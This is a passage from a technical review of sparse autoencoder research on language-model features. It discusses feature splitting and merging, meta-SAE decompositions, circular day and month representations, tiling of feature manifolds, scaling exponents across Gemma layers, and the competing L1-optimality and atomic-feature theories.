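This procedure can't detect all merged concepts, though. A latent that merges two equally strong perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which is barely above the threshold. One that merges three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even if the narrower dictionary has all three. The reconstruction error check helps somewhat, since adding a pure combination of well-represented features should increase the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did. But a dictionary of 768 latents represents many features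 badly, and adding a combination of those could still reduce the error.

Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching on two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They found the same pattern, but had to lower the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.4. Bussmann and Leask had already called 0.7 "somewhat arbitrary". Similarities vary continuously, so the share of novel latents depends partly on the chosen threshold.

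Some latents also look novel by chance. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6% would have counted as novel. That is far below 35% or 43%, which supports the claim that narrower dictionaries miss information, but it does not show that each novel latent is one feature.

Some refinements were close to several latents in the narrower dictionary, as composition would produce. Replacing the latents they resembled with refinements almost always reduced the number of active latents. This also fits the idea that part of the extra width goes to describing information the narrower dictionary already captured, but more sparsely.

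### Taking latents apart

If latents in a wide dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder instead of a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

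The decompositions were often easy to understand. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby used meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To test this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

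The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Replacing their directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are often not atomic, and that no single width gives a unique and complete list of features.

Different ways of counting therefore give very different answers for the same GPT-2 layer, which has 768 dimensions:

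| What counts as a feature | Count | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Every latent in the 49,152-latent dictionary | 49,152 | 64 |
| Every latent that is not a near-duplicate, from dictionaries up to that width | About 40,000 | 52 |
| Every meta-latent | 2,304 | 3 |

The last row is not an estimate of M, because Leask and colleagues chose the number of meta-latents, just as a researcher chooses the width of an ordinary dictionary. They also trained the meta-SAE for sparsity, so its latents could be combinations too.

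The decomposition was also incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, though this is far more than the roughly 5% that the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain. The remaining 45% could be the part of each direction that is specific to Einstein or to rugby, in which case "Einstein" would be a feature in its own right as well as a member of several families. The meta-SAE could also have failed to explain variance that it should have captured.

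Bricken and colleagues conjecture that true features with similar effects on the network's predictions have similar directions. If so, and if the layer stores a separate feature for each famous scientist, those features would probably share a component, and a meta-SAE would find it. Interpretable meta-latents would therefore be expected whether the network stores "Einstein" as a single feature or builds it out of parts, so finding them shows only that the directions have a common structure.

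Bussmann and colleagues' comparison suggests that some of the common structure comes from training. They trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of standard autoencoders and of autoencoders that had to reconstruct their input from their first latents alone. At the largest width, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the standard autoencoder's decoder directions and 42% in the other's. If all of the structure belonged to the network, the training objective should matter less.

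Leask and colleagues used only decoder weights for their meta-SAE. Shi and colleagues point out that they did not test activations or interventions, so it is unclear how the decompositions relate to the units the network uses. A more direct test would change one of the split latents at a time and check whether later layers respond differently to each. Makelov and colleagues found a suitable case in GPT-2 small, where a simple two-way distinction about word order was spread across at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents have separate roles.

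As an easier test, a reader of Bussmann and Leask's post suggested checking how often the split latents are active together. Latents that are rarely active together would be alternatives, like the letter and digit latents for base64. Latents that are usually active in some mixture would span a shared region of activation space, as red, green and blue do for colors, and might belong to one multidimensional feature.

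## Features that vary in more than one dimension

A color is one property, but specifying it takes three numbers, such as its amounts of red, green and blue. If a layer represents color in this way, no single latent can reconstruct it, because a latent has only one decoder direction. Researchers use the terms "multi-dimensional feature" and "feature manifold" for a feature whose values fill a curve, a surface or a subspace. Premise 2, which gives each feature exactly one latent, can't hold for such features. The number of latents they take up depends on the sparsity level and the target error as well as on the feature itself.

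### Days of the week on a circle

A layer could store a group of numbers, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, as separate one-dimensional features rather than one multi-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its values can split it into simpler features that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into features that vary independently. Dog breeds might split into features that never occur together, if each breed has its own direction and each dog has one breed. Points spread evenly around a circle can't be split in either way, because their two coordinates depend on each other and no straight line contains more than two of the points.

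To look for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing autoencoders by the similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, they found one group whose reconstructions had the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups that gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

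Mistral 7B uses these circles to calculate days and months. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems.

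Seven latents could in principle reconstruct the seven days exactly, and the circle would then look like seven ordinary features. But Mistral's activations also fall between the seven positions. "Very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. The distance from the center also varies with how strongly the feature is active, so the whole shape resembles a cone more than a circle.

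Nobody knows how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents for irreducibility, and their three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable examples and could not say why. The remaining groups may be hard to interpret, or there may be few multi-dimensional features to find.

### How many latents a circle takes

Suppose a layer stores one feature whose values lie on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has n decoder directions evenly spaced around the circle. The learned offset b is zero.

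If only one latent can be active, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest decoder direction. With n latents, the points with the largest error lie midway between two directions, at an angle of π/n from each, and their error is sin(π/n) times the radius. With 8 latents, this is 38% of the radius.

If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. They point right, left, up and down, and each point on the circle is a weighted sum of two neighboring directions. For example, the point (0.6, −0.8) activates the "right" latent at 0.6 and the "down" latent at 0.8.

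| Latents active at once | Largest error allowed | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the radius | 32 |
| 1 | 1% of the radius | 315 |
| 1 | None | No finite number |
| 2 | None | 4 |

Three latents 120° apart would also reconstruct the feature exactly with two active, though with larger activations. So one two-dimensional feature can take 3, 4, 32 or 315 latents, depending on the experimenter's choices.

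An L1 penalty gives the larger dictionaries a lower loss. With four latents, the total activation at angle θ is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27 around the circle. With very many latents, a single one reconstructs each point with an activation of about 1. At a penalty of λ = 0.1, the loss falls from about 0.122 with four latents to just under 0.098 with very many. Covering a feature with latents that each respond to a small part of it is known as tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on a circle and observed tiling, with the loss continuing to fall slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens before it levelled off.

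### Features with more dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the calculation to a feature that spans D dimensions. Let t be the feature's strength, ε the largest error allowed, and k the number of latents that can be active for this feature alone. If k is less than D, the number of decoder directions must be at least

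C · (t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

where C depends on D, k and how much of its subspace the feature fills. For the circle with one active latent, D = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. A tenfold reduction in error then takes ten times as many latents, as in the table.

The proof compares areas on a sphere. At strength t, the feature's values lie on a sphere of radius t in D dimensions. Any k decoder directions span a subspace, and the points on the sphere within ε of that subspace form a band. The band's share of the sphere's area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(D − k), which shrinks quickly as t/ε grows when D is much larger than k. There are at most k · N^k ways to choose up to k directions from a dictionary of N. The resulting bands must together cover the sphere, so N^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(D − k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

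For a feature with six dimensions, the bound grows as follows:

| Latents active for the feature | Exponent | Growth in the bound when the error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| 6 | None | None: six directions are exact |

In the last row, activations can be negative. An ordinary autoencoder has non-negative latents, so using one for each direction of each dimension would take 12 latents.

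The bound assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere in all D dimensions. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions doesn't fill such a patch. With one active latent, the number of latents needed to cover the curve grows only in proportion to its length divided by the error, as for the circle. Noise and interference also weaken the bound. If s features are active and their subspaces overlap by up to μ, Dalili and Mahdavi have to add the noise and μst to the permitted error. With ten active features and overlaps of up to 0.05, μst alone is half the strength of the feature, and the bound then requires few latents.

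Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that an L1 penalty can favor a larger dictionary even when a small one could reconstruct the feature exactly. Take λ = 0.2 and a point on the unit circle halfway between the "right" and "up" directions. Its true coordinates are 0.71 each, but the penalty shrinks both activations to 0.61, and the loss is 0.26. A fifth latent pointing diagonally would reconstruct the point at 0.9 alone, with a loss of 0.19. Their general result covers a feature that fills a sphere in D dimensions, where D is at least two. If the penalty is not too strong, adding any other direction from the feature's subspace to a set of D perpendicular ones lowers the average loss, even though the original D directions could already reconstruct every value.

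This proof assumes that every input gets the best possible latent activations, which a trained encoder may not produce. It also covers only the L1 penalty, and Dalili and Mahdavi say it does not show that TopK training must split features.

Their experiment with TopK suggests that splitting depends on the number of latents available. They built data in a 768-dimensional space from 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions, with four active at a time, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it. For each feature, they counted the latents that accounted for 90% of the reconstruction within its subspace.

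| Sparsity level | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| k = 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With k = 64, each of the four active features could have 16 active latents on average. The dictionaries used about two latents per dimension, as they would with one positive and one negative latent for each. With k = 32, the average fell to eight active latents per feature, and the largest features spread over hundreds of latents. The explained variance for those features fell from 93% to 47%, so the jump in latents is a sign that the dictionary was failing to represent them, not that it had tiled them accurately.

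### How tiling can use up a dictionary

Extra latents for common features are a problem for the width argument because those latents could have gone to rare features. Michaud and colleagues study this competition by adding manifolds to their allocation model. Without manifolds, a dictionary in this model gives one latent to each feature in order of frequency. The frequency of feature i is still proportional to i^(−(1+α)), but the loss on each feature now falls gradually with its number of latents nᵢ, as nᵢ^(−β). If β is small, the loss falls slowly, and a feature keeps benefiting from additional latents long after its first.

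In the best allocation, one more latent would lower the loss equally for every feature that has any. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

| Case | Features found by n latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | Proportional to n | Proportional to n^(−α) |
| β < α | Proportional to n^((1+β)/(1+α)) | Proportional to n^(−β) |

In the first case, common features get more than one latent each, but the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, so the width overstates that number by a roughly constant factor. In the second case, the factor grows without limit as the dictionary widens. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the number of features found grows as n^0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many. A million latents would then find roughly 7,500 features, and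 the most common one would have about a third of all the latents.

The loss curve is a power law in both cases, with the smaller of α and β as its exponent, so its shape is not enough to tell which case applies. A measured exponent of 0.2 could come from many rare features or from a few common manifolds whose loss falls slowly as latents are added.

One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold with a small β and let every other feature need only one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents then found only 3 million features. Setting β to 0.05 reproduces this figure, because once the manifold has about 97 million latents, adding another lowers the loss by as much as the first latent for a feature ranked near 3 million. The width of this dictionary therefore overstates the number of features it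 found by a factor of about 33.

### Whether trained dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues don't know which case describes real language models, and their experiments give some support to both. They trained autoencoders on points from hollow spheres, where the feature always has the same strength. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Any α above that would lead to the bad case.

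When the strength instead varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2D latents, which again suggests a positive and a negative latent for each dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the bad case, since features in real networks seem to vary in strength, as the cone-shaped representations of days and months show.

This seems to contradict the proof that L1 favors extra directions, which holds at any strength. The encoder may explain the difference. Suppose a latent should activate only for points on the unit circle within 15° of its direction. A threshold of cos 15°, about 0.97, achieves this. But if the strength can reach 2, a point 60° away gives a reading of 2 × cos 60° = 1, and the latent activates by mistake. A fixed threshold therefore can't pick out a fixed range of angles when the strength varies. Michaud and colleagues used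 ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which both depend on thresholds. TopK instead compares latents with one another, and the latent closest in direction has the highest reading at any strength. Tiling could therefore still be worthwhile for TopK dictionaries with a tight budget.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in *Gemma Scope*. If 32 latents tile a circle, neighboring directions are 11° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Very few latents in the dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had a neighbor that close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbor of each of these was dead. In an autoencoder for the image classifier InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbors, though these could be duplicates.

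The neighbor test detects tiled circles better than tiled features with more dimensions. In eight dimensions, 10,000 directions can be arranged so that no two have a similarity above 0.94, so a dictionary could use 10,000 latents on a single eight-dimensional feature without producing any near-parallel pairs.

Estimates of α don't settle the question either. Under the model's definition, the latent frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in *Gemma Scope* imply a negative α, which is below any positive β. Taken literally, this rules out the bad case, but tiling distorts the frequency ranking behind the estimate. If 1,000 latents tile a circle evenly, they all have the same frequency, so the ranking is flat across them. A shallow slope is therefore compatible with heavy tiling.

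Counts from language models suggest that latents outnumber dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped decoder directions by similarity in published dictionaries and counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance within each group. Among groups of more than three latents, the median was 1.67 latents per dimension for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. These ratios may understate the overlap, because grouping by similarity separates latents that point in perpendicular or opposite directions even if they represent the same feature.

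For the months in Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents, in a dictionary of 65,536, that activated on at least a fifth of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. Twelve latents made the dominant contributions around the circle. Some of the 77 may represent something more specific than the month, such as a particular kind of date, so they shouldn't all be treated as tiles of one feature. But a feature count based on the dictionary's width would include all 77.

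### Compact groups, tiles and mixtures

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a multidimensional feature. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the feature's subspace and represents all of its values. In shattering, different latents represent different regions of the feature, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group represents the whole feature.

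They prove that a dictionary can capture a multidimensional feature compactly under strict conditions. The dictionary must contain D directions that span the feature's subspace, the reconstruction error must be low, and no two decoder directions can be too similar. For a three-dimensional feature, the limit on cosine similarity is 0.2, which a dictionary with many split latents would exceed. The proof also assumes an ideal decoder that finds the best sparse combination of latents, which a trained encoder only approximates.

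Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 synthetic shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents on the data. The dictionaries captured the shapes most compactly when k, the number of active latents, was around four. Lower values shattered the shapes, and higher values diluted them. Raising k therefore doesn't reliably produce one compact group per feature, although the circle example might suggest that it does.

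They found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five autoencoder designs on one layer, with expansion factors of 8 and 16 and sparsity levels from 64 to 256, and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans.

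The latents for years show how a dictionary can mix strategies. Most of the dictionaries had latents for the last digit, each activated on every tenth year, and latents that carried information about the decade. Ten of each could identify any year in a century with two active latents. This resembles the composition of colors and shapes, except that both kinds of latent describe positions along one continuous quantity. For temperature, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Each label makes sense by itself, but a reader could not tell from either one that the two latents belong to the same feature.

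Merging such latents afterwards doesn't easily correct the count. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine latents, the three most important for each of three known manifolds (colors, days and temperature). The similarity of decoder directions failed to recover the groups. Latents in a compact group can be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Measures based on which latents are active together worked better, including a statistical model that also detects latents that are rarely active together, as tiles are. The test was small, but the failure of decoder similarity matters for the earlier attempt to collect latents without near-duplicates, which would count most tiles of a broad curve as separate features.

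### Differences between layers

If the shape of the activations determines how many latents a dictionary needs, the scaling law should vary between layers within one model. Zaher and colleagues tested this with 844 *Gemma Scope* dictionaries from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated how quickly the loss fell with width at each layer, holding the sparsity level at 50. Because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, they used a power law without a floor.

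Among three layers of the smaller model, the exponent relating loss to the number of latents fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as the measured curvature of the activations rose. Halving the loss would take about 20 times as many latents at the layer with the highest exponent and about 320 times as many at the layer with the lowest. Applying the same loss target to both layers would therefore give very different feature counts, even if they stored the same number of features.

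Zaher and colleagues described the shape of each layer's activations with measures such as intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a point can move while staying on the surface. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even though it spans two dimensions. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighboring activations, and measured curvature by how much further activations strayed from a flat approximation when the neighborhood grew from 30 points to 200.

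Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent across the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Geometry and scaling both change gradually with depth, so this could have been a coincidence. To test this, the researchers held out blocks of neighboring layers and predicted their exponents. Each geometric measure predicted them better than every formula based on depth alone. A relationship fitted on one model also predicted the exponents of the other, although both models belong to the same family and their dictionaries came from the same source.

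They then trained autoencoders on 150 synthetic surfaces, which let them vary intrinsic dimension and curvature separately and use the same training procedure at every width. For surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the loss fell with width, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for dimension. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

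The same division appeared in the three layers of the 2B model. When Zaher and colleagues included a floor in the fit, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers, and the apparent slowdown at more curved layers came from a higher floor.

Zaher and colleagues argue that some reconstruction error would remain even with unlimited width, because a curved surface bends away from the flat pieces that a few active latents can produce. To follow a surface of intrinsic dimension 15 closely around a point, a reconstruction may need 15 directions along the surface and up to 120 more for the ways it can bend, far more than 50 active latents can provide. The unit circle is a counterexample to the strict version of the claim that error remains at unlimited width. With n latents spaced evenly around the circle and one active at a time, the worst error is sin(π/n), which goes to zero as n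 grows.

The measurements also don't show that individual features are curved, since they describe all of a layer's activations together. Suppose 20 one-dimensional features of varying strength are active on an input. Other inputs with the same 20 active features fill a flat 20-dimensional region around it, so the estimated intrinsic dimension could be about 20. A larger neighborhood would include inputs with different active features, which lie outside that region, and the curvature measure would rise. A layer with more features active at once might therefore look higher-dimensional and more curved, even if each feature were a straight line. The intrinsic dimensions at the six layers with more than two usable widths, roughly 15 to 26, are compatible with either account.

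## Whether splitting ends: two opposing theories

Wider dictionaries split latents, merge features and tile curved ones. Inferring the number of features from dictionary width works only if these changes eventually stop. If they do, a wide enough dictionary could settle on a fixed list of latents that a researcher could count. Otherwise, the list keeps growing as the dictionary widens. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether splitting ends. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that with an L1 penalty, the best dictionary keeps splitting until every direction in the data has its own latent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that wider dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of atomic features, which the layer combines to build all its activation vectors.

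### One latent for each ray of data

Dorrell analyzes the L1 loss, but lets the latent activations take whatever values minimize it instead of computing them with an encoder. With no limit on width, the loss favors merging features that are active together on any input. If an input activates two latents that point in different directions, replacing them with one new latent that points along the sum of their contributions gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. So in the best dictionary, no input activates two latents with different directions.

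With an L1 penalty and unlimited width, each input has at most one active latent, which points from the learned offset b towards the input's activation vector. Vectors on the same ray from b can share a latent, since they differ only in how strongly they activate it, but vectors on different rays need separate latents. The result is the same as with k = 1, although the experimenter never set k.

Dorrell also shows that training becomes a convex problem when the dictionary is wide enough, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. The proof replaces the latent activations with a table that records how much the activations overlap for every pair of the N data points. The loss is a convex function of this table. Width matters only because a narrow dictionary cannot produce every possible table, and N(N + 1)/2 latents are enough to produce them all. For the 8 billion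 vectors in Bricken and colleagues' dataset, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents, far too many to train in practice. The best solution itself needs at most one latent per data point.

### How the penalty and the offset set the width

Consider a data point at distance r from b, with a latent pointing straight at it. The L1 penalty shrinks the latent's activation to r − λ/2. If r is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero, and the point needs no latent at all. The loss on the point is

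r², if r is at most λ/2

λr − λ²/4, if r is larger

The squared error on a point outside the radius is λ²/4 even at unlimited width, so the L1 penalty alone gives the dictionary a minimum reconstruction error.

These losses depend only on the data points' distances from b, so the best b keeps those distances small overall. When λ is very small, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The narrowest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each distinct ray from b that passes through a data point more than λ/2 away from b.

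For some data, this number is small. If all the points lie on a line, b is their median and the other points lie on either side of it, so two latents are enough for any amount of data. If more than half of the points sit at one end of the line, as when a feature is absent from most inputs, the median is at that end and one latent is enough. Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four ever activated, one for each arm.

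Language model activations are unlikely to be this tidy, because an input usually combines several features at varying strengths. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active on every input, with strengths that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The data then fills a square with b at its center, and practically every point lies on its own ray from b.

| Penalty λ | Points that need a latent | Narrowest best width, 1,000 points | Narrowest best width, 10,000 points |
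|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | About 970 | About 9,700 |
| 0.6 | 72% | About 720 | About 7,200 |
| 1.0 | 21% | About 210 | About 2,100 |
| Above 1.41 | None | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the layer stores two features. Ten times as much data requires ten times as many latents, because new points lie on new rays. A stronger penalty lowers the width because more points fall within λ/2 of the center. In this example, the narrowest best width depends on the dataset and the penalty but not on M.

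### When the extra latents pay off

Dorrell derives a test for whether one more latent could lower the loss. If a solution is locally optimal and no error vector x − x̂ is longer than λ/2, adding a latent cannot lower the loss, and no dictionary of any width can achieve a lower one.

A dictionary that describes inputs as combinations of features always fails this test. At an optimum, the error vector has a projection of exactly λ/2 on the direction of each active latent, because the penalty shrinks the activation by that amount. If two latents with different directions are active, the error vector must be longer than λ/2. So even if every latent matches a true feature, a wider dictionary would have a lower L1 loss.

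The gain can be tiny, though. Suppose 20 perpendicular features are active on an input at strength 1, and λ is 0.2. Twenty separate latents give a loss of 3.80, and one latent dedicated to the combination gives 0.88. The dedicated latent therefore lowers the loss by 2.92, but only on inputs with the same combination. A latent for a feature that the dictionary lacks lowers the loss by 0.81 on every input where the feature is active. If the combination occurs only once, a latent for the missing feature lowers the total loss more if that feature occurs at least four times in the dataset. Latents that memorize single inputs therefore become worthwhile only after the dictionary has nearly every feature that appears more than a few times. Latents for combinations that recur often become worthwhile much earlier, and these are the ones that inflate the width of real dictionaries.

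Trained dictionaries appear to be far from the limit. Dorrell examined a public dictionary for GPT-2 small's residual stream with 24,576 latents, 32 times the layer dimension, and a loss of 0.14. With its training penalty, λ/2 is about 3% of the length of a typical activation vector, measured from the mean. A loss of 0.14 implies error vectors of about 37% of that length, 12 times too long to pass the test. Under the L1 theory, widening this dictionary would still bring large gains, but the theory does not determine whether they would come from new features or finer combinations.

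The same dictionary did meet the condition that no latent is active only when another is, which rules out a parent and its child. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of frequently active latents on web text like the training data. Some pairs violated the condition on French, German or computer code, so it can fail. But it is easy to meet, since one token where the more specific latent activates without the other can be enough.

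These results apply to an L1 penalty with ideal latent activations. Dorrell does not analyze TopK training, which does not penalize the total activation.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues, the same three researchers who distinguished linear representation from linear accessibility, start from a postulate about the network. Every activation vector is an exact sum of features from a fixed list of M, with at most s of them active on one input and no negative strengths. The feature directions must also meet a condition called the lower restricted isometry property. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and v any list of strengths, positive or negative, with at most 2s nonzero entries. For some constant γ between 0 and 1,

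‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

The condition means that no small group of features can come close to cancelling out, so the strengths can in principle be recovered from the activation vector. If two different sets of s active features gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2s features with length zero, which the condition rules out.

They add an assumption called richness: any s features can be active together, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill the space those features span. They then prove a uniqueness theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct every activation vector exactly and meet the same isometry condition:

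- No such dictionary can make do with fewer than s active latents.
- A dictionary with M latents and s active latents has to be the list of features itself, up to the order.
- A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2s active latents on some input.

The last point is the hardest to prove. Peng and colleagues link each feature to the latents that a smaller dictionary would use to build it. Any group of up to 2s features needs at least as many latents as features, because the features' directions are independent. Any group of up to s features can occur on one input, so together they can use no more latents than one input can activate. If that limit is below 2s, these two facts are enough to pair every feature with a different latent, so the dictionary must have at least as many latents as there are features.

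For almost all choices of feature directions, they prove a stronger bound. An exact dictionary of n latents, with n above d, needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − n)/M

active latents. With d = 4,096, leaving out just 10% of the latents raises the requirement to 411.

Under these idealized assumptions, the width argument works. If k is at least s and below 2s, the reconstruction error can reach zero only when n is at least M, and a researcher could identify M as the narrowest width with zero error. But real dictionaries never reach zero error, and the theorem does not cover exact dictionaries that are wider than M and use s or more active latents, where further splitting would appear.

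### What a dictionary narrower than M recovers

Since M is probably far beyond any trainable width, Peng and colleagues also study dictionaries that are too small. Their recovery principle concerns a dictionary with k = s whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible at its width. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(n) the sum of these fractions over all features beyond the n most frequent. The dictionary recovers every feature for which

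pᵢ ≥ C · T(n)

where C is a constant that does not depend on n or M. A wider dictionary has a smaller T(n) and so recovers a longer stretch of the frequency ranking, starting from the top. The more frequent features stay.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as i^(−1.5), as in the earlier example with a million features, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the cube root of the width, so a million latents would guarantee about 100 features, ignoring the constant. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and think the bound is far from tight.

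The basic version assumes that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other, which rules out a parent and its child. A second version covers families of one parent and two children, and concludes that a wide enough dictionary has a latent for each of the three.

This would make some feature splitting temporary. Suppose a layer stores features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has only one latent for all three, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two mixed in, and it activates for both animals. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent, so there is again one for pets in general. The third latent helps only if the strength of "pet" can vary separately from the strength of "cat". If the two always occur in the same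 ratio, two latents already reconstruct everything. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents "molecules".

### Three predictions, tested on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different text will share latents, and that general latents lost to splitting will return at larger widths. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 (d = 3,072) and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (d = 4,096). Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts with each model and trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

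They called a latent persistent if every wider dictionary contained a partner with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, with no partner used twice. For comparison, they retrained some of the Gemini dictionaries from a different random seed.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Same width, different seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
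| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents at width 4,096 reappear at every width up to 131,072. This headline result is the most favorable row in the table, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that widening a dictionary replaces everything in it. More frequently active latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies. Persistence measured by activation pattern was somewhat lower, 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron at width 4,096.

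The percentages depend on k. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-latent dictionaries with k = 128, persistence dropped from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

Dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five mixtures of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%. This baseline is weak because components with similar variance can rotate freely from one dataset to the next. Eight of the ten pairs of mixtures also had texts in common.

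**The return of general latents.** They embedded 200,000 single words and looked for the latent that best identified words starting with "a". The table groups the test words by their first two letters and gives the share of each group on which that latent activated in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
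| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general "a" latent. At 131,072, the general latent was present again alongside the specific ones. For word prefixes, cities and biological species, at every level of the hierarchy, single latents identified categories best on average at one of the two largest widths.

The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the smaller dictionaries. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, splitting can begin and end without the width passing any threshold related to M.

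### Where the theories conflict

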